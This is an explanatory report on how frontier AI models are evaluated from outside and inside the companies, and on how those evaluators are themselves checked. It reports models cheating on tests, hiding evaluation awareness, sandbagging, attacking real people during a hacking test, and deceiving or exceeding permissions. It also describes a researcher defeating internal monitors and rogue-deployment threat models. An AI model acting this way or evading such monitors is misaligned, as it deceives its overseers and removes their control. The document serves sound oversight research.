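A falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less aware of being tested. Apollo's figure dropped from 43 percent for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint to 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions in its card that the newer model might simply show its awareness less. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a precedent in Claude Opus 4.6, which was better than its predecessor at identifying tests but mentioned them much less often. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, because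 more capable models should be better at concealing what they know.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and experiments on whether it does have had mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make the results of an obvious test look far more reassuring than they should.

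Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found nearly the opposite. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring made a large one, in opposite directions for true and false descriptions.

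The two findings may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment told the model that it was in a test and that the test was about behaviour, which is a strong hint about the right answer. A model that guesses the test's purpose wrongly might do worse than usual, for instance by continuing despite a warning because it concludes that it is being graded on finishing the job. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely mistaken about the purpose in about 70 percent of samples.

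Evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is, but it gives little reason to dismiss bad behaviour. An evaluator who writes "it only did this because it thought it was a test" is assuming that the model can tell tests from real situations. During a hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they used. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

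An honest evaluator reports how often the model was aware of being tested, how they measured this and, if possible, how it affected the results. cheema criticises Anthropic because its card gives little idea of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The evaluator should then narrow the conclusion to account for awareness. The AI Security Institute did this for GPT-5.6 Sol. It treated its sabotage results as "initial evidence" against a strong tendency towards explicit, targeted sabotage, and said they should be read cautiously because of evaluation awareness and the small range of scenarios.

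Avoiding artificial tests is one promising way for developers to get round the problem. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply, and checked the new replies for misbehaviour. The model very rarely reasoned about being graded in these runs. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real record it knew, the predicted rates of misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The method is harder to apply to agents, because software has to imitate the files and tools they would have used. Outside evaluators would also need access to users' conversations, which raises privacy problems. Past conversations are also a poor guide to how a model will behave in uses that nobody has tried yet.

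### The checklist applied to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

Good access doesn't guarantee a valid result. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had unusually deep access but still couldn't measure the model's abilities reliably because the model cheated on the tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

METR's three estimates of the time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the affected attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Deep access helped METR see the problem, but solving it would have required tests the model couldn't exploit.

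How often a model cheats also depends on the test. The AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in 12 percent of its hacking samples with GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly less than the 15 percent it found with GPT-5.5. Readers could form quite different impressions of the new model depending on which of the two reports they read.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The table goes through its published report item by item.

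| What to look for | What METR disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Access to the final checkpoint and the "railfree" version | Which of the two produced each figure |
| Tasks and trials | The name of the task suite | The number of runs |
| Elicitation | The agent software, and the setup guide that OpenAI supplied | The token budget, and whether more effort still helped |
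| Comparison models | More detected cheating than any public model on the same software | The cheating rates themselves |
| Human baseline | Part of the measure, which is in hours of human work | Little |
| Uncertainty | Ranges of 5 to 40 and 13 to 11,400 hours | A range for the highest estimate, which METR considered beyond reliable measurement |
| Failed or excluded runs | Results under all three ways of scoring, and a warning about lost data | The number of runs affected |
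| Transcripts read | Examples of the cheating it found | How many transcripts people read, and how much cheating they might have missed |
| Threshold set beforehand | OpenAI's published "Critical" level for AI that improves itself | A time horizon that would have counted as reaching it |
| Evaluation awareness | "Substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment | A rate, or an estimate of the effect |

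METR did best on the items that mattered most here. It showed how much the answer depended on scoring, and it declined to call any of the figures robust. Most of the gaps are missing numbers, and METR could probably have added each one in a sentence.

METR's own measurement contributed little to its conclusion, because the estimate was too uncertain to show that the model falls short of automating AI research. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores. These are a reasonable basis for an expert judgement, but the judgement could be wrong if the model broke with the trend or if OpenAI's scores understated the model's abilities.

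METR was reassured because OpenAI had caught the model's misbehaviour. That reassurance is justified only if worse tendencies would be about as visible as the cheating was. A model that was deliberately hiding its aims would have more reason to avoid detection.

A fair one-sentence summary is that METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, and judged from the trend and from OpenAI's data that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's system card came fairly close to this. In it, OpenAI repeated METR's warning that the measurement was not robust, and acknowledged that METR had considered results and incident reports from OpenAI. But OpenAI left out all three estimates, so someone who read only the card would know that the measurement had failed but not how far apart the estimates were. OpenAI also added its own suggestion that the cheating might partly reflect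 better instruction following and training for persistence.

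## Do evaluators working inside the company solve the problem?

Much of what METR knew about GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour came from incident reports that OpenAI had written and chosen to share. Embedded evaluators, who work in a developer's offices or systems for weeks or months, could look for such incidents themselves.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. First, some of the most severe risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might sabotage the training of its successor. Second, other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent and what staff do when an agent misbehaves. Third, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being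 tested, makes the tests less reliable.

Apollo cites the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing at OpenAI. An evaluator who received the final model shortly before its release would have arrived too late to prevent it. Apollo sells evaluations and would gain if companies had to let evaluators in, but the facts support its argument here.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR took a step in this direction in early 2026, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May. Most earlier evaluations had looked at a single model around its release. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models and told it how their staff used them.

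The report assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The answer depends on whether the agents are able to start one, whether they would try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

METR tested the agents' ability with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. On one benchmark, agents had to rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, and they completed tasks that would take a person weeks. They did much worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

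To judge whether agents would try, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each on how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its instructions and how hard the agent had tried to hide this. On difficult tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so the companies' private disclosures mattered a good deal.

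One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March, testing safeguards by acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems and reports that it exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But the monitors had not been watching the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The companies' best models can't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a model would have to write its plans where a monitor could read them. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to beat the monitors.

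METR found that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reassuring half of that finding assumes an "active investigation", which requires somebody to suspect a problem first. It also depends partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which METR could not check just by running the models. The monitor experiment covered only some of Anthropic's systems, so it provides little evidence about the monitors at the other three companies. METR also disclosed that it wants good relations with the companies, which is another reason for caution.

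Even so, METR could set a limit on the risk without several of the caveats it had needed before. Its warning about the coming months also looks sound, because the Hugging Face break-in came two months later. The break-in was uncomfortably close to the rogue deployment METR had described, although OpenAI's agents were taking an authorised test.

### The promises of September 2026

After the break-in, the heads of the two companies promised to give evaluators inside access. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

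The White House accord is less demanding than Altman's promise, since a company can work with independent evaluators without giving them a desk or a staff login. When OpenAI announced its pilots in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the promise. Mowshowitz thought this looked like a retreat from the promise, though he hoped the pilots would be a step toward keeping it.

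"Employee-like" access is also vague, because a new recruit in marketing and the head of a training team don't see the same things. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more useful standard, under which evaluators get the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators would also get anything else they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing.

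### What the companies have offered so far

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic in October with those of the four pilots that OpenAI announced on 16 November.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and duration | Systems covered | Who sets the scope | Payment | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Internal tools, and evidence on how AI speeds up research | Unclear | None | Unclear |
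| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | In dispute | Unclear; Apollo usually charges a market price | OpenAI's general protocol |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring is planned | OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets priorities within it | None | OpenAI's general protocol |
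| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only, and selected alignment tests | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on requests for more | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers; number and duration unclear | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's general protocol |

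In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will search that run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, read what the model did during training and see what the monitors flagged.

Some of these arrangements give evaluators generous amounts of time. METR's researcher at Anthropic in March had about 15 working days. Six Apollo staff working full-time for four months would have roughly 500 working days in total. Transluce's six weeks contain 30 working days before subtracting holidays, 50% more than the usual benchmark of 20, but they begin in early December and run over Christmas and New Year.

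Evaluators face tighter limits on what they can see and whom they can talk to. Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. It plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and the developer have not settled the details.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

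OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects the relationships to deepen over time. It also pointed out that embedded evaluations have no standard yet. A company has good reason to keep track of who discusses its secrets with outsiders. But this rule may discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, because someone worried about a safety problem may not want the employer to know about the conversation before it starts, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

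Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but readers should still know when a company has considered buying its evaluator.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, the one with Apollo had run into problems. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

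*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, but that didn't address the scope.

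Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, judging the access offered "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and less than OpenAI had announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's announcement had called the work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access".

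Meinke described the full scope, whereas Mark Chen described the initial access. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages, so it may have meant to start small and add more later. But even for the first stage, OpenAI had promised in its announcement to provide selected models and checkpoints, along with monitoring systems and the behaviours they had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo was getting less than that. The word "selected" gave OpenAI some discretion, but probably not enough to justify the difference.

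Both sides had reasons to present the matter as they did. Apollo was negotiating and could hope public pressure would win it more access. OpenAI had used arrangements like this one to argue against publicly led oversight of AI, and a failed pilot would weaken that argument. The talks were continuing as of 5 December. OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the agreed scope and a list of what Apollo has received.

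The public learned of the problem before Apollo had published any findings. This is a point in favour of the pilot's terms, because OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator under a stricter contract might have spent the four months on one piece of one training run and disclosed that only on the last page of its report.

### Compare the promise, the scope, the access and the claims

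The dispute suggests a method for checking any embedded evaluation. Outsiders can start with what the company promised, then look for the scope in the signed agreement, the access the evaluator actually received, and the claims the evaluator is supposed to assess. Any of these may differ from the one before it.

Apollo was promised employee-like access. OpenAI announced narrower access, to a list of selected materials for the first of two stages, and Apollo says it was offered less than that. But the four claims Apollo was to assess remained as broad as before. The table shows what assessing each claim would take, and how far Apollo could get if Meinke is right about the scope.

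| Claim | Evidence needed | What one part of one model's training could show |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | Data and rewards from all of the training | Whether that part gave such an incentive |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The trained model, and freedom to design new tests | Little, unless Apollo can test checkpoints from that part |
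| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Records of what agents did inside the company | Nothing |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Raw reasoning from many settings, and the monitors that read it | Whether the reasoning was readable in that part |

On this reading, Nightingale's judgement is hard to fault. Apollo couldn't establish any of the four claims, and it would have no evidence for the third.

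Even the first claim would remain mostly untested. Suppose the training had eight parts and one of them rewarded subversion. An evaluator who could examine only one part, picked at random, would have a one in eight chance of finding the problem, even with perfect methods. A reader who initially saw a 20 percent chance of such a problem would still see an 18 percent chance after a clean result. If the company picked the part, the evaluator might be even less likely to find the problem.

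The wording of the claims matters too. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot, set out four claims that developers must be able to make to continue safely. One was that subversive reasoning "would be detected". The pilot's corresponding claim is that it would be "detectable". A company could pass the pilot's version of the test with its monitor switched off, because reasoning is detectable if someone reading it could spot the problem. For the reasoning to be detected, a monitor must be running, cover that agent and raise an alarm that somebody acts on.

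Another of the original claims was that strong evaluations suggest a model has no propensity for subversion. In the pilot, the claim is that evaluations do not elicit that propensity, which is easier to establish because a model that has it may not show it if it recognises the evaluations. Apollo's announcement of the pilot used similar wording to OpenAI's, so there is no sign that OpenAI imposed the change. A reader should still check that the final report's conclusion doesn't return to the stronger claim.

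The method gives a more favorable result for Transluce. Its six weeks with a handful of models fall well short of employee-like access, as Transluce acknowledges, but it is only asking how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). For that, it can read selected tests and many transcripts, and run some of its own tests on the same models. This could be enough to find serious weaknesses in the tests it sees, but not to vouch for the rest, especially if OpenAI made the selection.

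The evidence in METR's first assessment at OpenAI also fits its question better, because METR asks about misbehaviour in one training run and gets records from that run. OpenAI could later mislead people by citing the result as evidence about all its models, but METR has not been asked to show anything that broad.

### The case for and against embedding

Embedding evaluators inside the company helps most with shallowness, and it can also give them more time. It does little to prevent the developer from shaping the evaluation, and could make that problem worse.

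The main benefit of embedding evaluators is that they can investigate surprising results. If someone testing a model through an API sees an odd result, they can run the test again or send the company a question. An embedded evaluator can look up how the company trained that checkpoint and talk in person to whoever trained it. Charnock and colleagues also expect embedded evaluators to respond faster after an incident, because they already have access and know the systems. The Hugging Face investigators had neither advantage, and spent part of their six days at OpenAI working out which data they were missing.

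Embedding also weakens the security objection to deep access, because the most sensitive material never has to leave the building. But people on site come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, and making them wait before they join a rival. Some of these precautions conflict with the purpose of embedding. For example, an evaluator who is supervised at every meeting is unlikely to hear much that the company didn't plan to reveal.

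An AI company would also find it much harder to keep up appearances for months than the factories in Gujarat would for an auditor's visit they could prepare for. This is one reason to prefer the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In the meantime, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots both have a fixed length.

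Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises one objection in its title. Suppose a company announces that six evaluators spent four months in its offices and raised no serious concerns. The announcement would be true whether they read thousands of logs and tried hard to break the monitors or spent ten weeks waiting for a login. Either way, the evaluators' presence would impress many readers more than a short test through an API, even if the test had revealed more.

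The objection is correct, but it is a reason to ask what embedded evaluators did rather than to keep them outside. METR's three weeks at Anthropic are persuasive because METR said what its researcher attempted, what worked, and why a model would have found it harder. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written from the evaluators' side, similarly warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. To show that findings do influence its decisions, the developer could publish which recommendations it will adopt and report its progress, as Charnock and colleagues propose.

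Closeness to the company's staff is a harder problem. An evaluator who spends months with a safety team will learn things that no document contains, but will also come to like some of the team, pick up their assumptions and perhaps begin to see a recurring fault as normal. METR's social ties to AI companies were already a concern before any of its staff worked inside one as evaluators.

The company can also influence who does the evaluation. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could misuse them to turn away people known for harsh reports. Outsiders could detect this only if the evaluator disclosed the rejections.

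Some precautions against capture are easy to adopt. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots provide for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues propose cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, but a long enough wait would also give evaluators less reason to try to win a job at the company they are assessing. Evaluators could rotate their staff, though they would lose some of what those staff had learned. They could also have a colleague who never works on site review the draft and check whether the findings sound milder than the evidence. Using several evaluators helps too, provided their questions overlap. OpenAI's four assessors mostly examine different things, so one assessor's lenient judgement may never be compared with a stricter one.

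Companies can also withdraw their permission, as Gyges pointed out about METR's place at Anthropic, and Apollo's dispute shows how much can still be negotiated after both sides have signed. Charnock and colleagues compare embedding to inspections in banking, nuclear power and food production, where outsiders have long worked on site. The comparison supports the idea that a company can host inspectors without losing its secrets or halting its work. It fits the present pilots less well, because the American examples they cite rest on statutes and federal regulations, while the pilots depend on the company's invitation.

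According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that companies can instead stay safe by hosting outside organisations. Even if the government can't do the testing itself, a law could still require companies to admit qualified private evaluators to do it. Illinois's SB 315 is a partial step, requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they are complying with its rules on safety frameworks. The developer still chooses and hires the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat.

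## Who checks the evaluators?

Once Illinois starts requiring audits, someone will have to tell good auditors from bad ones. Readers of outside evaluations already have the same problem. Checking evaluators and their reports is called meta-evaluation, and its six main methods catch different faults.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure standards | Poor conditions and declared conflicts of interest | Anything the evaluator leaves out or nobody asks about | AEF-1 checklists |
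| Repeat tests by a second evaluator | Mistakes, luck and lenient scoring | Blind spots that both evaluators share | Epoch AI's retest of o3 on FrontierMath |
| Tests with planted flaws | How often the evaluator finds a known problem or raises a false alarm | Problems unlike the planted ones | The sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues |
| Accreditation | A lack of skill, staff or procedures | Careless work by a competent firm | California's planned designations |
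| Public scorecards | Differences in what organisations disclose or promise | Whatever the scorers can't see | Scores for developers' safety frameworks |
| Comparison with events after release | Overconfident or mistaken findings | Rare problems, and ones nobody notices | METR's warning two months before the Hugging Face break-in |

### Repeat tests, planted flaws and track records

Repeating a test is the most direct way to check its result, but the second evaluator needs the same model, computing budget and questions. All three had changed when Epoch AI retested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, so the lower score didn't show that the first score was wrong. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* also notes that the same input can produce different outputs, so a single run can't settle a disagreement.

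The second evaluator also has to be able to run the model, which can't be assumed even of governments. An international network of government evaluation institutes, whose ten members include Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom, has published three joint testing exercises. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran any models. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. A joint test credited to ten members may therefore contain only one or two sets of measurements.

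One direct test of an evaluator is to prepare several models, plant a hidden flaw in some of them, and ask the evaluator which ones have it. The share of flaws found estimates *d*, the chance that a test detects a problem that exists. The sandbagging experiment was a trial of this kind, with two flawed models and three honest ones. Including the honest models made it possible to see the investigators' false alarms.

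Two planted flaws are far too few to estimate *d*. If an evaluator found nine of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for *d* would run from about 55 percent to almost 100. A clean result from that evaluator could then lower a reader's suspicion that a model was dangerous from 20 percent to anywhere between almost zero and 10 percent. Finding 45 of 50 would narrow the interval to between 78 and 97 percent, and the reader's remaining suspicion to between 1 and 5 percent.

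Planted flaws are an imperfect test of evaluators, because a fault that researchers train into a model on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Evaluators may also work harder than usual if they know they are being tested. It would be best to hide a flawed model among an evaluator's ordinary assignments, but this requires the developer's cooperation.

Building a track record takes longer. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a serious incident at 5 percent for each of 20 models, and none of them has one. That would happen 36 percent of the time if the evaluator was right, and 12 percent of the time if the real risk was twice as high, so 20 releases without an incident are little evidence of which is true. Warnings are also hard to score, because if the developer fixes the problem, the warning looks mistaken.

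Claims about safeguards are easier to score. If an evaluator reports that a model resists jailbreaks, many people will try to prove otherwise within weeks of the model's release. To score any claim fairly, outsiders also need evaluators to keep their old findings public and mark what they got wrong. SecureBio promises to publish errata when it finds a mistake or changes its mind.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a scorecard that grades developers on their promises. One developer got 25 percent for replication by third parties, because it did not commit to having any evaluation repeated and would work with outsiders only if it judged this necessary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for similar public assessments of auditors. Whoever scores the auditors should give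 credit for admitting limits, so that candid evaluators don't get the lowest scores.

### AEF-1, clause by clause

AEF-1 is a disclosure standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025 with a checklist to fill in. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and Transluce's Conrad Stosz is the standard's first author. METR staff contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and METR has published completed checklists with its reports. SecureBio also helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it.

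The table lists the standard's main conditions alongside SecureBio's account of how it meets them. SecureBio says its practices expand on AEF-1, so some may be stricter than the standard.

| Part of AEF-1 | Condition | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Open-ended queries at the least, and ideally access to internals; enough computing power to explore; enough time | Asks for versions close to the released one, and for versions without filters or safety training. Says in its report if access was insufficient |
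| Control (section 2.2) | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Lets no developer control its research or assessments |
| Conflicts of interest (section 2.4) | The evaluator discloses relevant conflicts, including shares held by the developer's competitors and staff who currently work for either | Charges some companies for its costs, never depending on the result, and discloses whether it was paid |
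| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator decides the scope, methods and presentation of results | Controls its analysis and its own report. Developers see the report first and can point out confidential information |
| Transparency | The report describes methods and results | Lists the tests, tools, settings, model versions and access window |
| Sensitive information | The evaluator protects it | Withholds hazardous details and trade secrets, but gives developers no right to remove unfavourable findings. Says whether redactions affect the conclusions |

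The access condition is flexible. An evaluator who can only make open-ended queries could meet the minimum, though that is little more than the black-box access that Casper and colleagues considered insufficient for a rigorous audit. The standard's 20 business days are also only "often necessary". An evaluation can therefore satisfy AEF-1 and still be too shallow to support a particular claim.

SecureBio keeps some test questions entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the questions others have seen may have learned them in training. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores, which makes it harder to train a model for particular questions.

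### What a completed checklist reveals

An AEF-1 checklist shows what the evaluator is willing to state publicly about its finances, access and staff. This is often more than a system card contains, and it gives other people specific claims to dispute. But the evaluator fills in the form itself, and even truthful answers are of little use if the questions are poor.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) collects cases where the checklist questions didn't bring out evaluators' ties to developers. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". METR answered "No" for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Another person left OpenAI for METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but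 the checklist for that report doesn't mention the earlier job. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI and is credited on that model's system card.

Medical and scientific journals usually ask about recent competing interests as well as current ones. PNAS, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months. A similar rule would lead to many more disclosures in a field as small as AI evaluation, but it wouldn't have to exclude anyone.

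Section 2.4's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could already cover a pending job offer, however the narrower question is worded. METR disclosed the talks with Anthropic, which is how Bak-Coleman could cite them. Readers therefore learned of the talks despite the narrower question, but a less open evaluator could answer that question correctly without disclosing similar talks.

Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. In such cases, American heart associations sensibly let experts with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote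 on the affected recommendations.

A checklist for one evaluation also can't capture an evaluator's hope of being invited to do the next one. Adan and colleagues address this by asking whether evaluators can publish freely and test aggressively without risking their access. In their review of twelve African evaluation projects, researchers who designed their own tests but depended on others for computing, data, funding or models never achieved more than partial independence. They count free credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. The twelve projects are a selection, and most are unrelated to frontier safety, but METR's reliance on free tokens raises the same question about independence.

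In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum set tougher terms for work inside companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for full editorial control and rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. More than 100 people had signed it when it came out. The autumn pilots don't clearly meet these terms. METR, for instance, accepted broad redaction rights at Anthropic.

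### What the industry's guidance covers

The leading developers published their own guidance first. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) covers outside checks of what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. But the member companies recommend such checks only "where appropriate". They leave the timing and depth to the developer, so a reader can't use the guidance to show that a three-day test was too short.

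OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is much more specific about method. It asks evaluators to check for five things that distort scores:

- cheating that earns credit without doing the task
- refusals
- questions the model has already seen or can look up
- broken tasks, such as ones with missing files or wrong answer keys
- deliberate underperformance

It also recommends reporting the cost per success when a model can try repeatedly. If a model completes an attack in 5 percent of attempts, at $50 an attempt, an attacker could expect one success for every $1,000 spent, despite the low success rate.

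OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run its models at least once with Codex, its own agent software. This is a reasonable baseline because many users will do the same. But a Codex run alone would not be enough, since METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared to do worse in Codex than in METR's software.

The playbook doesn't cover who pays the evaluator, who controls the report or how long the testing should last. An evaluator could follow all of it under a contract that lets the developer block publication. OpenAI addressed some of these issues in its September principles. If a report "followed OpenAI's playbook", readers can infer something about the quality of the tests but not about the evaluator's independence.

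NAAIMES (2026), the government network that includes Kenya, also published best practices for third-party evaluators in July, but the guidance covers only automated tests.

### Four levels of assurance

AEF-1 sets a minimum. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, and his colleagues propose a scale above it, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Research Institute (AVERI), which aims to set standards for such audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. His co-authors on the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could expect more work if companies adopted the scale.

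| Level | What the audit involves | How far a reader could rely on it | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers one system | Limited confidence, provided that what the company said is true | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and risks across the company | More confidence, and about more than one model | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
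| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | High confidence in the company's practices as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Very high confidence, even if the reader distrusts the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work on GPT-5 fits AAL-1 well, because METR measured one model and relied on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained that model. The *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 was closer to AAL-2, because METR looked at how four companies used and monitored their best internal models. But METR tested the monitors at only one company, and it still had to trust the companies' statements about training. Apollo's work at OpenAI could go further if Apollo gets the range of records that OpenAI announced. If it gets records from only one part of one model's training, its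 work would be unusually deep in that area but still fall short of a company-wide audit.

A single label doesn't show that unevenness. One evaluator might examine a model's training in detail but never see the company's security, while another does the opposite. A report should therefore give the evidence for its level in each area. Who assigns the level also matters, because an evaluator that grades its own work has a reason to choose a higher level.

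A level describes the audit, not the company. It matters most when the results are reassuring, because a serious danger found by an AAL-1 audit would be just as real as one found by an AAL-4 audit.

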